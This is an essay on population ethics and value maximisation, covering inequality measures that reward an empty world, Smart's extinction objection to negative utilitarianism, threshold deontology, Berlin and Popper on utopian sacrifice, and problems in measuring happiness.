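Huemer argues that neither equality nor priority for the worse off matters in itself. He compares three worlds, which we can call Few, Mixed and Level. A welfare of 1 represents a life just worth living.

| World | First million people | Second million people | Total welfare (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 101 | do not exist | 101 |
| Mixed | 102 | 1 | 103 |
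| Level | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Huemer says Mixed is better than Few because the first million people gain a unit of welfare and the second million get lives worth living. Few is better than Level because it has more total and average welfare, and neither world has any inequality. So Mixed must be better than Level. But Level contains the same people as Mixed and is perfectly equal, with only slightly less welfare than Mixed. Egalitarians and prioritarians recommend just this kind of trade, so Huemer concludes that both are wrong.

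An egalitarian could deny that Mixed is better than Few, since Few has no inequality. Huemer responds that this puts equality ahead of everyone's interests, including those of the worst off. A prioritarian could deny that Few is better than Level, since under the square-root rule a life at 101 has a moral value of about 10, while two lives at 50 have a combined value of about 14. But this is Persson's welfare diffusion again, since a world with less welfare counts as better because more people share it. A conditional egalitarian may accept that Mixed is better than Few and that Few is better than Level, but still prefer Level to Mixed, which makes these preferences circular. Huemer objects that someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each exchange and end up where they started.

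Huemer maintains that his premises are less controversial than egalitarianism, partly because the political left and right disagree about equality but not about the premises. Yet his conclusion implies that a million people should live at a welfare level of 1, barely better than not living, so that another million can have 102, when all of them could have had 50. Many people will be surer that this is wrong than they are of any general principle for comparing populations of different sizes. The argument does show that they have to give up something they would otherwise believe.

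### How equality measures score an empty world

The levelling down objection compares worlds with the same people in them, but a machine or regime that aimed to minimise inequality could also change the number of people. Most egalitarians hold what Arrhenius and Mosquera call *negative egalitarianism*, the view that unequal relations between people are bad and equal relations are neutral. The simplest measure of inequality on this view counts the pairs of people whose welfare differs.

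| Population | Unequal pairs | Equal pairs | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people at 10, 50 at 4 | 2,500 | 2,450 | 0.21 |
| 5 people at 10, 5 at 4 | 25 | 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 people at 4 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 |
| 1 person at 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | undefined |

If inequality is measured by counting the pairs of people who are unequally happy, an empty world gets a perfect score because it has no such pairs. Someone who aimed only to minimise this count could do as well by killing everybody as by making everybody equally happy. They would also have a reason to shrink an unequal population while keeping the same proportion of people at each level of happiness, since cutting the population to a tenth cuts the number of unequal pairs to a hundredth. The same problems arise if the measure adds up the sizes of the gaps instead of counting the pairs.

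The Gini coefficient does not improve under proportional shrinking. For an empty world it is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. But a programmer has to decide how the software handles an undefined value, and one who entered 0 for convenience would give extinction a perfect score. Even without that mistake, a world with a single survivor scores 0.

Arrhenius and Mosquera defend an alternative, *positive egalitarianism*, which counts unequal relations as bad and equal relations as good. An empty world gets no credit, while a hundred people at the same level get credit for 4,950 equal pairs. To support the idea, they compare two people at 10 and 20 with a population of one person at 10 and 999 at 20. The second population has 999 unequal pairs instead of one, but it also has 498,501 equal pairs and looks very close to perfect equality. The Gini coefficient is about 0.17 for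 the first population and about 0.0005 for the second.

One of Shlomi Segall's objections is that the person at 10 in the larger population is worse off than 999 people instead of one, and more isolated. Arrhenius and Mosquera agree that this is worse in one way, and say that positive egalitarians can decide how much weight to give it. In another case, Segall compares a population of 999 equals and one person who is 49 units below them with a population of 1,000 people who are each one unit above the next. He finds the second more acceptable in terms of equality, although nobody in it is equal to anyone else. Arrhenius and Mosquera's reply to this case is convincing. The second population has 499,500 unequal pairs, with gaps of up to 999 units, so even negative egalitarians should think it worse.

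Segall's strongest objection is that if equal relations are good, a huge population of people whose lives are all barely worth living could be better in terms of equality than a small population of very happy people. Arrhenius and Mosquera answer that equal relations at low levels of welfare could count for less, and that the total value of such relations could have an upper limit. They also stress that a world can be better in terms of equality without being better overall. But they prefer to accept that adding equally miserable people, whose lives are not worth living, is in one respect an improvement.

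This matters if somebody uses the measure as a target. Arrhenius (2013), in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, acknowledges that under positive egalitarianism no population is perfect, because adding more equal people always improves it. Positive egalitarianism therefore replaces the incentive to empty the world with an incentive to fill it. It also does not discourage levelling down. When the hundred people in the first row of the table all end up at 4, the unequal pairs disappear and the number of equal pairs roughly doubles, so world B beats world A on both counts.

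### Combining equality with average welfare

A government can avoid rewarding levelling down by measuring equality and welfare together. One simple way is to multiply mean welfare by (1 − Gini). The table adds world C, where the rich give up 4 units and the poor gain 2.

| | Mean | Gini | Mean × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A (10 and 4) | 7 | 0.21 | 5.5 |
| World B (everyone at 4) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
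| World C (everyone at 6) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The measure ranks A above B, and it still favours redistribution that helps the poor at some cost to the total. The combined score equals the average welfare of the worse off of two people drawn at random, where the same person can be drawn twice. In world A there is a three-in-four chance that at least one of the two is at 4, so the score is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5. Making somebody worse off cannot raise the lower welfare level in any pair, so the measure never rewards levelling down in a fixed population.

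The protection depends on the weight given to equality. If a ministry multiplied by (1 − Gini) three times instead of once, world A would score about 3.4 and world B would still score 4, so the ministry would prefer B. Its measure would be a tradeoff proxy with the weights badly wrong, and the ministry would be what Parfit calls a strong egalitarian.

Combining the two does not settle the philosophical dispute, since one part of the formula still improves in world B. Some philosophers think egalitarians were wrong to separate that part from the rest. Weber reports Thomas Christiano's argument that anyone who wants people to have equal amounts of something must also think more of it is better than less, so levelling down is not an improvement even in egalitarian terms. Jensen (2003), in *What is the difference between (moderate) egalitarianism and prioritarianism?*, also questions the usual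 definition, which starts from a separate ranking by inequality.

For policy, the more pressing problem is that the combined measure counts only people who are alive. If the poorer half of world A died, everyone left would be at 10, and the score would rise from 5.5 to 10.

### Levelling by catastrophe

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that the largest falls in inequality have come from four kinds of violent shock: wars that mobilise whole societies, radical revolutions, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. In Japan, the share of income going to the richest 1 per cent dropped from about a fifth in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945, as war and wartime controls wiped out their returns on capital. The collapse of the western Roman Empire destroyed the great fortunes that had depended on it. That was closer to pure levelling down, because many ordinary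 people also became poorer.

The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made workers scarce, so wages rose and land lost value. Suppose a plague kills half of each group in world A, and the surviving poor then rise from 4 to 6 while the surviving rich fall from 10 to 8. The Gini drops from 0.21 to 0.07 and the combined measure rises from 5.5 to 6.5. Many of the survivors are better off, but neither measure accounts for the half of the population that died.

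Critics doubt that violence is as necessary or as reliable a way to reduce inequality as Scheidel suggests. The economic historian Guido Alfani has found that the plague that struck northern Italy around 1630 did not reduce inequality as the Black Death had, partly because wealthy families had learned by then to keep their estates together when heirs died. Evidence for the distant past is also thin, and historians often have to infer wealth from tax registers or house sizes. In the twentieth century, trade unions, wider voting rights and new welfare programmes developed alongside the wars, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the fall in inequality.

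Latin America is the clearest peaceful exception. Inequality fell in most of its countries in the 2000s without a major war or plague. Scheidel regards these falls as modest and possibly temporary, and they were smaller than Japan's. But they came largely from higher pay for less skilled workers and cash payments to poor families, and poverty fell at the same time.

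## Should a value be pursued at catastrophic cost?

Most egalitarians who see something good in levelling down would still refuse to do it, because they also care how well people's lives go. Someone who cared about only one value would not have that reason to refuse. Suppose a ruler cares only about natural beauty, which scores 60 in a world of eight billion people and would score 90 if forests grew over their empty cities. The argument for emptying the cities goes as follows.

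1. Natural beauty is good in itself, whether or not anyone benefits from it.
2. More of it is always better.
3. No amount of other goods outweighs a gain in it.
4. So the empty world is better, and the ruler should choose it.

The same argument works for equality, justice or knowledge. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either a premise or the claim that people should always bring about the better world by whatever means necessary.

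Someone who accepts the person-affecting claim denies premise 1, since the empty world benefits nobody. Premise 2 is false of goods that people can have enough of, such as universal suffrage, which can't increase once every adult has a vote. Most people would deny premise 3, because they think beauty matters but not that much.

Denying premise 1 protects people only from being sacrificed for values that benefit nobody. Preventing suffering and making future generations happy both benefit someone, and either can seem to justify terrible sacrifices.

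### Justice as a duty and as a goal

The Latin maxim *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "let justice be done, though the world perish", sounds like the conclusion of this argument applied to justice. Immanuel Kant defended the maxim, and he came close to premise 3 in a 1797 passage about letting criminals off punishment for the sake of some benefit, translated in *Kant on the Price of Justice Foregone* (Harper's, 2007). He rejects the saying that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish, and asks what value would be left in human beings living on earth if justice were gone.

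Kant gave the maxim a much milder reading in *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, an appendix to his essay *Perpetual Peace*. He took it to mean that justice should reign even if all the rascals in the world perish from it. On this reading, people in power must not restrict or extend anyone's rights out of sympathy or dislike. They must respect those rights "however much sacrifice it may cost the ruling power", so the sacrifice falls on the ruler, and the maxim gives the ruler no reason to destroy anybody. Kant warns readers not to take it as permission to insist on their own rights with extreme rigour. He also lets rulers postpone reform until a better time, because he thinks even a bad constitution is better than none.

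Kant is describing a duty, which tells a person what to do or not to do, rather than a goal, which is a state of the world to bring about. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* similarly distinguishes the demand to maximise whatever we value from the sense that there are certain things we ought or ought not to do. Suppose that by convicting one innocent man, a judge can prevent a mob from lynching five innocent people. A judge with a duty not to act unjustly refuses, but one whose goal is to minimise injustices convicts him, because one injustice is fewer than five.

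The difference between a goal and a duty grows with the stakes. An official whose goal is to minimise the number of murders over all of history could have a reason to kill everyone. Killing all eight billion people alive would add eight billion murders but prevent all later ones. If there would otherwise be a million murders a year, the total would be lower after 8,000 years, so an official who looked further ahead than that would have a reason to do it. An official with a duty not to murder would have no such reason, however far ahead they looked.

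A duty can still require someone to stand by during a catastrophe that they could have prevented by acting unjustly. Lewandowski (2019), in *Problem interpretacji zasady Fiat iustitia, ruat coelum*, argues that most readings of the closely related maxim "let justice be done, though the heavens fall" make it useless for practical decisions. He proposes applying it only to a final decision, one that affects how we judge the whole life of a person or of humanity. Even then, he says, the proposal succeeds only if having no permissible way to avoid a catastrophe can be a reason to accept it.

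### How many lives outweigh a duty?

*Deontologists* think that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results than the alternatives. Some accept that we must let a catastrophe happen if such an act is the only way to prevent it. In a thesis on the subject, Cook finds it more plausible to allow exceptions in extreme circumstances. The philosopher Jeff McMahan firmly opposes torture, but argues in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* (2008) that the case against it cannot plausibly be absolute.

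*Threshold deontology* is the usual way of allowing exceptions. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes the version held by the legal philosopher Michael Moore. Moore holds that one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if the results would be better. If enough people are at risk, torture becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory.

Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, torturing someone to save 999 people is forbidden but torturing them to save 1,000 is allowed. One more life makes the difference, even though saving one life is never enough to justify torture. A sharp threshold also creates a strange incentive. If 999 people are in danger, a rescuer who puts one more person in danger is then allowed to torture an innocent person to save them all.

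One reply is that many real boundaries are vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Similarly, three lives may clearly be too few and a million clearly enough, with no exact threshold between them. This reply avoids the need for a sharp line but does not explain why the permission changes at all.

A better reply explains the change by holding that the duty to rescue people always applies and grows more stringent as more of them are in danger, until it becomes more stringent than the duty not to torture. The threshold is the point where this happens, and the number of people need not be special, just as there is nothing special about the number of kilograms at which a rope breaks. This reply makes the duty not to torture one consideration among several, and Cook discusses the worry that moderate deontology is really a kind of pluralism.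 People who want to avoid catastrophe have little reason to object to that.

The two duties can't grow in strict proportion, though. If killing one person is justified only by saving a thousand, then killing ten million is justified only by saving ten billion, which is more people than are alive. A fixed ratio would therefore forbid killing ten million people even to save the rest of humanity.

Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that absolute duties also cause trouble when people are uncertain about the results of their acts. Nearly everything people do carries a tiny risk of killing someone. If killing is infinitely bad, a tiny risk of it is infinitely bad too, which makes driving to work as bad as murder. Giving the duty not to kill absolute priority without infinite numbers avoids this result, but then people must always choose the act with the smallest risk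 of killing, and could never drive. A government that gave absolute priority to preventing deaths would face the same problem and might end up with something like the confinement regime.

Barrington shows that ignoring small risks can make an act's permissibility depend on irrelevant details. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray. Both ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3 per cent. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he may not test it. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, containing 99 and 101 civilians, with a 0.2 per cent chance of each. She ignores both possibilities, so she may test it. Barrington instead proposes ruling out every act whose expected violation of duty, added up over all the ways it could happen, is too serious, and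 then choosing the best remaining act.

### Smart's argument against minimising suffering

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. *Negative utilitarianism* goes further and holds that our only duty is to minimise suffering. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, a short 1958 reply, R. N. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly.

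1. If the ruler does not use the weapon, people will suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
2. If the ruler uses it, they will not.
3. So negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler must use the weapon.
4. But using it would be wicked.
5. So negative utilitarianism is false.

Smart adds that the theory would also allow painless murder on a smaller scale, perhaps under state licences, as long as grief and disorder did not cause more suffering than the killings prevented.

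Popper paired the principle of minimising suffering with two others, that we should tolerate the tolerant and that there should be no tyranny. Smart answers that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if the world had ended. Even if the other two principles are independent, Smart thinks that anyone who took reducing suffering seriously would let it override them. This last step is weak, because someone who holds three principles need not let the same one win every time. Smart's argument works against minimising suffering as the only aim, but not against treating it as one aim among several.

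The numbers of malaria cases, people in poverty and crimes are common measures of social progress, but all of them would fall to zero if everyone died. Killing everyone now alive would even reduce the total number of deaths over time, because they will all die eventually and every future birth adds another death. Using rates instead of counts does not solve the problem, because the share of people in poverty also falls to zero if all the poor die. This flaw matters little when a ministry lowers the figures by treating patients and raising incomes.

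Knutsson (2019), who finds it appealing to give happiness no moral weight, writes that negative utilitarians can answer Smart by saying that little of value would be lost, because most sentient beings fare badly. On a scale from −10 to 10, two experts rated the lives of American dairy cows at 4 and 0, and those of caged hens at −8 and −7. Knutsson goes further and denies that any experience is positively good. On this view, what people call pleasure is only the absence of discomfort or relief from it, so a painless death deprives nobody of anything. The view is consistent, but people who enjoy their lives have little reason to accept it, and Knutsson concedes that the disagreement seems to come down to fundamental judgements.

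Negative utilitarians can also say that killing everyone would probably not minimise suffering in practice. Wild animals would go on suffering without humans, and if all life on Earth died, creatures that suffer might evolve again. People who want less suffering also have strong tactical reasons to cooperate with others. These are good reasons for negative utilitarians not to look for Smart's weapon. But the moral objection remains, because the theory still implies that using the weapon would be right if it worked as described. Knutsson makes the same point about the suggestion that negative utilitarians should train themselves never to consider killing. Even if that is the best disposition, killing everyone could still be the right act under the theory.

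Knutsson's main reply is that *traditional utilitarianism*, which aims to maximise happiness minus suffering, can also require killing everyone.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and new beings replace them | 300 | 200 | 100 |

A negative utilitarian prefers the second future, while a traditional utilitarian prefers the third, in which someone kills eight billion people to make room for others. If the only options are replacing humanity or letting it continue, only the negative utilitarian would spare us, because replacement increases suffering from 40 to 200. Knutsson thinks killing to prevent harm, as when the police shoot an attacker, is generally easier to defend than killing to create more happiness.

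Knutsson concludes that these cases give no reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. That seems right for the theories as he states them, but someone who finds both implications monstrous could still reject both theories. The debate has since moved to other cases. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson agrees that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism, but he offers new objections that he thinks have none. The Center replies that these have counterparts too, and worse ones.

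*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) changes the theory so that it no longer requires anyone to end all sentient life. The revised theory is based on needs, which include autonomy and not suffering, according to the abstract quoted in *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry*. If meeting some people's needs would frustrate others' needs, the theory requires a fuller ethical analysis before anyone acts. Killing people who want to live frustrates their need for autonomy, so the theory no longer automatically favours using the painless weapon.

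Some philosophers would welcome the end of humanity. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes David Benatar's view that it would be better "if there were no more people". Parfit was inclined to disagree, because he thought our descendants might make the future very good. But even someone who agrees with Benatar that this outcome would be better can deny that anyone may kill to bring it about.

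### Berlin and Popper on final ideals

In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argues that people commit atrocities for an ideal when they believe it would solve every human problem for good, because no cost could then seem too high. If a revolution would kill ten million people but make every later generation better off, for ever, the total gain would eventually exceed any finite loss, however little each generation gained. The believers also think that they alone know the way, so they treat people who resist as ignorant or malicious. They want humanity to be happy, which would benefit people, so denying premise 1 does not stop them.

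Berlin blames this way of thinking for the mass killings under Lenin and Mao, among others. The ideals he names in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, quoted in *Isaiah Berlin and altars of history* (2012), include justice, progress, the happiness of future generations and even liberty. In *A Message to the 21st Century* (Berlin, 2014), a statement written for a 1994 ceremony, he says he is not a historian and cannot speak with authority about the causes of these horrors. Fear, greed and love of power may have mattered more than he allows, but his argument about what such a belief commits people to does not depend on the history.

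Berlin answers the believers with *value pluralism*, the view that there are many ultimate values and some conflict. If the strong are completely free, they will use their freedom to oppress the weak, so complete liberty and complete equality cannot coexist. A world with every good thing in full is therefore impossible, even in theory, and people have to settle for what Berlin calls "so much liberty for so much equality". He accepts that desperate situations may call for extreme measures, but he thinks no compromise is justified on some things, such as slavery and torture for political ends.

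Pluralism does not refute premise 3 on its own. Someone can agree that liberty and equality are both ultimate values and still put equality first every time they conflict. To reject premise 3, a pluralist must add that the other values sometimes win. The revolutionary in the example doesn't need a perfect world either, since a slightly better one that lasts for ever would be enough. Berlin's practical point, that the deaths are certain while the promised society may never come, is harder to answer. He borrows it from the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who called an infinitely remote end a trap.

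In his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*, Popper advises governments to remove concrete evils such as poverty and disease and to leave the pursuit of happiness to individuals. People can usually agree on which evils are worst, because those who suffer from them can describe them. They disagree about the ideal society, and science can't settle the matter, so planners who insist on one ideal have to suppress its rivals. Ideals also change during the decades it takes to reach them, so early sacrifices may turn out to have led in the wrong direction. Popper adds that the reasoning used to sacrifice this generation for the next would also sacrifice the next for the one after it, so no generation would ever benefit.

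*Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints a 1940 lecture in which Popper recommends *piecemeal* reform, which changes one institution at a time. If a new insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and the government can adjust the scheme. Rulers who rebuild a whole society upset so many people that they have to ignore most complaints, including complaints that were evidence the plan was failing. Popper grants that engineers can design whole factories at once, but says they can do so because they have learned from a long series of small improvements, and nobody has that experience with whole societies.

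The piecemeal method, not the aim of fighting evils, protects against Smart's ruler, whose weapon would remove every evil. A government that tackles malaria one district at a time, listens to complaints and reverses its mistakes will not end up killing the patients. But some changes can't be made in small steps. A country can't switch from driving on the left to driving on the right one road at a time. Gradual reform can also prolong a great wrong, as it would if a government freed slaves over fifty years instead of at once.

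### Absolute priority, unbounded weight and bounded weight

Premise 3 gives a value absolute priority, but a value with much lower priority can also justify a catastrophe. Suppose that ruining the world would reduce welfare by 1,000 units and increase natural beauty by *v*. The table shows how large *v* must be before the ruin counts as an improvement.

| Weight given to beauty | What a gain of *v* is worth | When it outweighs the ruin |
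|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | More than any amount of welfare | Any gain at all |
| Unbounded and constant | *v* | *v* above 1,000 |
| Unbounded but diminishing | 100 × ln(1 + *v*) | *v* above about 22,000 |
| Bounded | 500 × *v* / (*v* + 100) | Never |

If the weight has no upper limit, diminishing returns only raise the gain needed to justify ruin. The gain of 30 in the opening example would justify it only under absolute priority, but someone who could cover a billion planets with forests might reach the other thresholds too. A bound gives protection only if it is low enough. If the bounded weight could approach 5,000 instead of 500, a gain of more than 25 would justify the ruin.

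Limiting how much a gain can be worth matters even more when success is unlikely. With a constant weight, a one-in-a-million chance of gaining two billion units is worth 2,000, enough to justify the ruin. If the gain can never be worth more than 500, the same chance is worth at most 0.0005. A limit also answers Berlin's revolutionary, whose endless series of gains outweighs any number of deaths only if the gains' total value is unlimited.

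A bound on the value of beauty is easy to accept, but a bound on the badness of suffering is much harder. If that badness had a limit, torturing another million people in a world with enough misery already would make it almost no worse. In a related result, Barrington proves that, given modest assumptions, the claim that some amount of one good is better than any amount of another conflicts with the principle that we can ignore people whom a choice does not affect. Without that principle, whether a village should build a hospital or a concert hall might depend on how many people are suffering on a distant planet. Someone who finds this absurd can leave the badness of suffering unbounded, but then needs a duty not to kill, or some other value with enough weight, to rule out using Smart's weapon.

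There is also a case for accepting great losses in pursuit of a value. People already trade lives for lesser goods when they build roads, knowing that some drivers will die. If each of a million such trades is right, it is hard to see how all of them together could be wrong. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to the losses a value can justify has to say that the millionth trade differs from the first. That is plausible when the benefit is another road, but less so when it is another person's freedom.

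The best examples of accepting catastrophic cost for a value involve refusing to do wrong. Suppose an invader offers to spare a country if it hands over a small minority for extermination. Many people think the country should refuse, even if resisting will cost more lives than there are people in the minority. Kant asked what value would remain in human life without justice, and his question has force here because the survivors would owe their lives to a massacre they had helped carry out. But the country is protecting particular people and refusing to take part in murder, which is different from emptying cities to improve a score. Even this refusal becomes harder to defend if the invader would otherwise kill everyone, because the minority would then die either way.

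## Would maximising happiness avoid the problem?

Health scores, equality and natural beauty can all rise while people become miserable. One reply is that governments should maximise happiness itself instead of pursuing these things. This could also fail, because nobody can observe happiness directly, so a government would in practice maximise what people report, which is another proxy. Even a perfect measure of happiness would leave something out if other things also matter in a life.

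### Adding up life satisfaction

Surveys usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Some economists convert the answers into wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point on the scale for one person for one year. In its 2021 guidance, the British Treasury valued a WELLBY at about £13,000 so that officials could compare gains in wellbeing with their cost.

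Suppose a ministry can afford one of two programmes. Therapy would raise 1,000 people from 5 to 5.5 for two years, producing 1,000 × 0.5 × 2 = 1,000 WELLBYs. New ambulances would save 20 people, who would each live another ten years at 7. The value of those years depends on the *neutral point*, the score at which being alive is no better for someone than being dead.

| Neutral point | Therapy | Ambulances |
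|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 × 10 × 7 = 1,400 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 |

The ministry cannot tell from the survey answers where the neutral point is. If it puts the point at 5, a person at 3 subtracts two WELLBYs from the total for every year they live, so the total is higher if they die sooner. Putting it at 0 removes this incentive to let people die, but implies that no life can be worse than none.

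### Bond and Lang's objection

The sum also assumes that going from 2 to 3 is as large a gain as going from 7 to 8. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that survey answers do not justify this kind of assumption. Many surveys offer only ordered categories, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and nobody knows the distances between them. Here are two invented towns, scored in two ways that both respect the order.

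| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 0, 1, 2 | Average if scored 0, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Town B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Town B is happier on the first scoring and Town A on the second.

Researchers often deal with this by assuming that the happiness behind the answers follows a normal distribution. Bond and Lang show that the ranking is still reversible unless both groups have exactly the same variance. Suppose one group has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Now replace each person's happiness, h, with e^h. Everyone stays in the same order, but the distribution becomes log-normal, and its average is

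e^(old average + variance / 2)

That gives about 4.5 for the first group and 6.9 for the second, so the second group is now happier. The new scale stretches the top, which favours the group with more people there.

Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and could not establish any of them from the order of the answers alone. One was the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but countries do not become happier as they grow richer. Bond and Lang say that whether the paradox exists depends on whether happiness is distributed normally or log-normally.

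Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik defend the scales by arguing that most results reverse only if people use the scale very unevenly, which is possible but implausible. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that the less satisfied people say they are with a job, a neighbourhood or a partner, the more likely they are to leave, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. This is decent evidence that the steps on the scale are roughly equal, if the urge to leave grows in proportion to unhappiness.

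Other economists suggest comparing medians, since rescaling cannot change which group has the happier middle person. That works for research, but median happiness would be a bad target, because a government that maximised it would have no reason to care what happened to the least happy 49 per cent.

Lang prefers to look at suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. Bond told Medical Xpress (2019) that several measures are better than one, although people find a single score "really seductive". Lang's indicators are easier to interpret than a happiness score, but a government that maximised them would again be using a subset proxy.

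### When a government maximises reported happiness

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer use happiness data in their research but oppose making national happiness a government's objective. At present, few people have anything to gain by lying in a happiness survey. If budgets depended on the results, a region could exaggerate its misery to get more money, and a government facing an election could adjust the survey to improve the results without forging any answers. Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives markedly lower when interviewers asked them about politics first, so moving one question could make a country appear to have become happier.

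Campbell's law applies to happiness measures too, but Frey and Stutzer also object to the role that maximising happiness would give citizens. Instead of deciding for themselves what to pursue, citizens would supply happiness scores for officials to maximise. Frey and Stutzer would rather use happiness research to inform public debate and compare institutions.

Bhutan has gone further than most countries in making happiness an official aim. Its Gross National Happiness Index covers nine equally weighted domains, among them psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use and good governance. It counts a person as happy if they have enough in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators. The formula is

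index = share who are happy + (share who are not × the average share of indicators in which they have enough)

In the official results for 2022, 48.1 per cent of people were happy and the index was 0.781, up from 0.743 in 2010. The 2022 figures are consistent if the remaining 51.9 per cent had enough in about 57.8 per cent of the indicators, since 0.481 + 0.519 × 0.578 = 0.781.

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index counts people as happy if they have enough in at least 66 per cent of its nine equally weighted domains. Six domains come to 66.7 per cent, so someone could fall short on everything in psychological wellbeing, health and governance and still count as happy. On the other hand, propaganda that cheered everybody up would change only a small part of the index, and the score doesn't rise when people get more of something they already have enough of.

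The index also covers only people who live in Bhutan. In the early 1990s, well before the first index, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled the country or were expelled, and most ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. A survey of residents would not have recorded how unhappy they were.

### The experience machine

Even if a government could measure everyone's happiness exactly, maximising it might be bad for people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Someone floating in a tank would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know that it wasn't real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, because we want to actually do things and not just feel that we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality. If those things matter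 for their own sake, a government that put its whole population in tanks would maximise happiness but ruin people's lives.

People might refuse to enter the machine simply because they dislike giving up the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, and to choose whether to leave.

| What students learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
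|---|---|
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Nothing | 46% |

About half of these students would give up an agreeable life for one they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if only experience mattered to them. But far fewer would have chosen to stay if contact with reality mattered to them above all else. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

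Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84 per cent of students refused Nozick's original offer, many for reasons that Nozick had meant to exclude, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Weijers then asked people to choose between the machine and reality for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half their life in each, so that neither option was the status quo. Opinion split almost evenly. Attachment to the status quo therefore seems to explain much of the usual refusal, though a large minority still chose reality over pleasure for the stranger.

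A hedonist can explain the remaining refusals too. In ordinary life, people who care about truth and real friendship tend to end up happier, and those who are easily fooled get hurt. So we would expect a dislike of deception to persist even in an imaginary case where it does no damage. The hedonist can also ask what is going badly *for* the person in the tank, who notices nothing wrong. Critics answer with the case of a man whose wife and friends secretly despise him. Many people think his life is going badly even if he never finds out, but a hedonist will attribute that judgement to the same dislike of deception.

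I don't think either side has a decisive argument here.

Neither explanation settles who is right, but a government would have to act on one of them. Putting everyone in tanks would be a catastrophe if hedonism is false, and no one would be left outside to reverse the decision.

### Contentment with deprivation

People can also become content with bad conditions without any machine. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour to illustrate adaptive preferences. These form when people stop wanting something because they cannot have it, through a process they neither choose nor notice.

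Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argues that this makes happiness a poor guide to how the very deprived are doing, since people with no hope of change learn to take pleasure in small mercies. One of his examples is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, who were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about their situation before a government programme encouraged them to discuss it.

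The widows may have felt ill and not said so, or had a lower standard for good health. In either case, a hedonist can agree that the survey mismeasured their welfare. The case is harder for a hedonist if the widows really were content. Suppose a ministry can raise a poor person's happiness by one point with either a clinic that costs $200 per person or a campaign that costs $5 per person and teaches the poor to expect nothing better. The campaign produces forty times as much happiness per dollar.

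The hedonist's best answer is that hunger and illness hurt people regardless of what they expect, so the clinic will usually do more for happiness in the long run. This is convincing for hunger but less so for education or the vote, because someone who has never imagined having them may not suffer from lacking them.

Dismissing people's contentment as adaptation is also dangerous. The philosopher Serene Khader warns that outsiders can be too quick to call poor women's preferences adaptive, when the women may dislike their situation but accept it as the best option available. A government that may ignore contentment whenever it suspects adaptation can override almost anyone's preferences.

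### The Repugnant Conclusion

A government that maximises happiness also has to decide whether to maximise the total or the average. The total can rise because people are happier or because there are more of them.

| | People | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| World Z | 2 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion |

A large enough population of people with lives barely worth living has more total happiness than a smaller population of very happy people. If a larger total makes a world better, then the larger population is better, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagined such lives as containing little beyond potatoes and Muzak.

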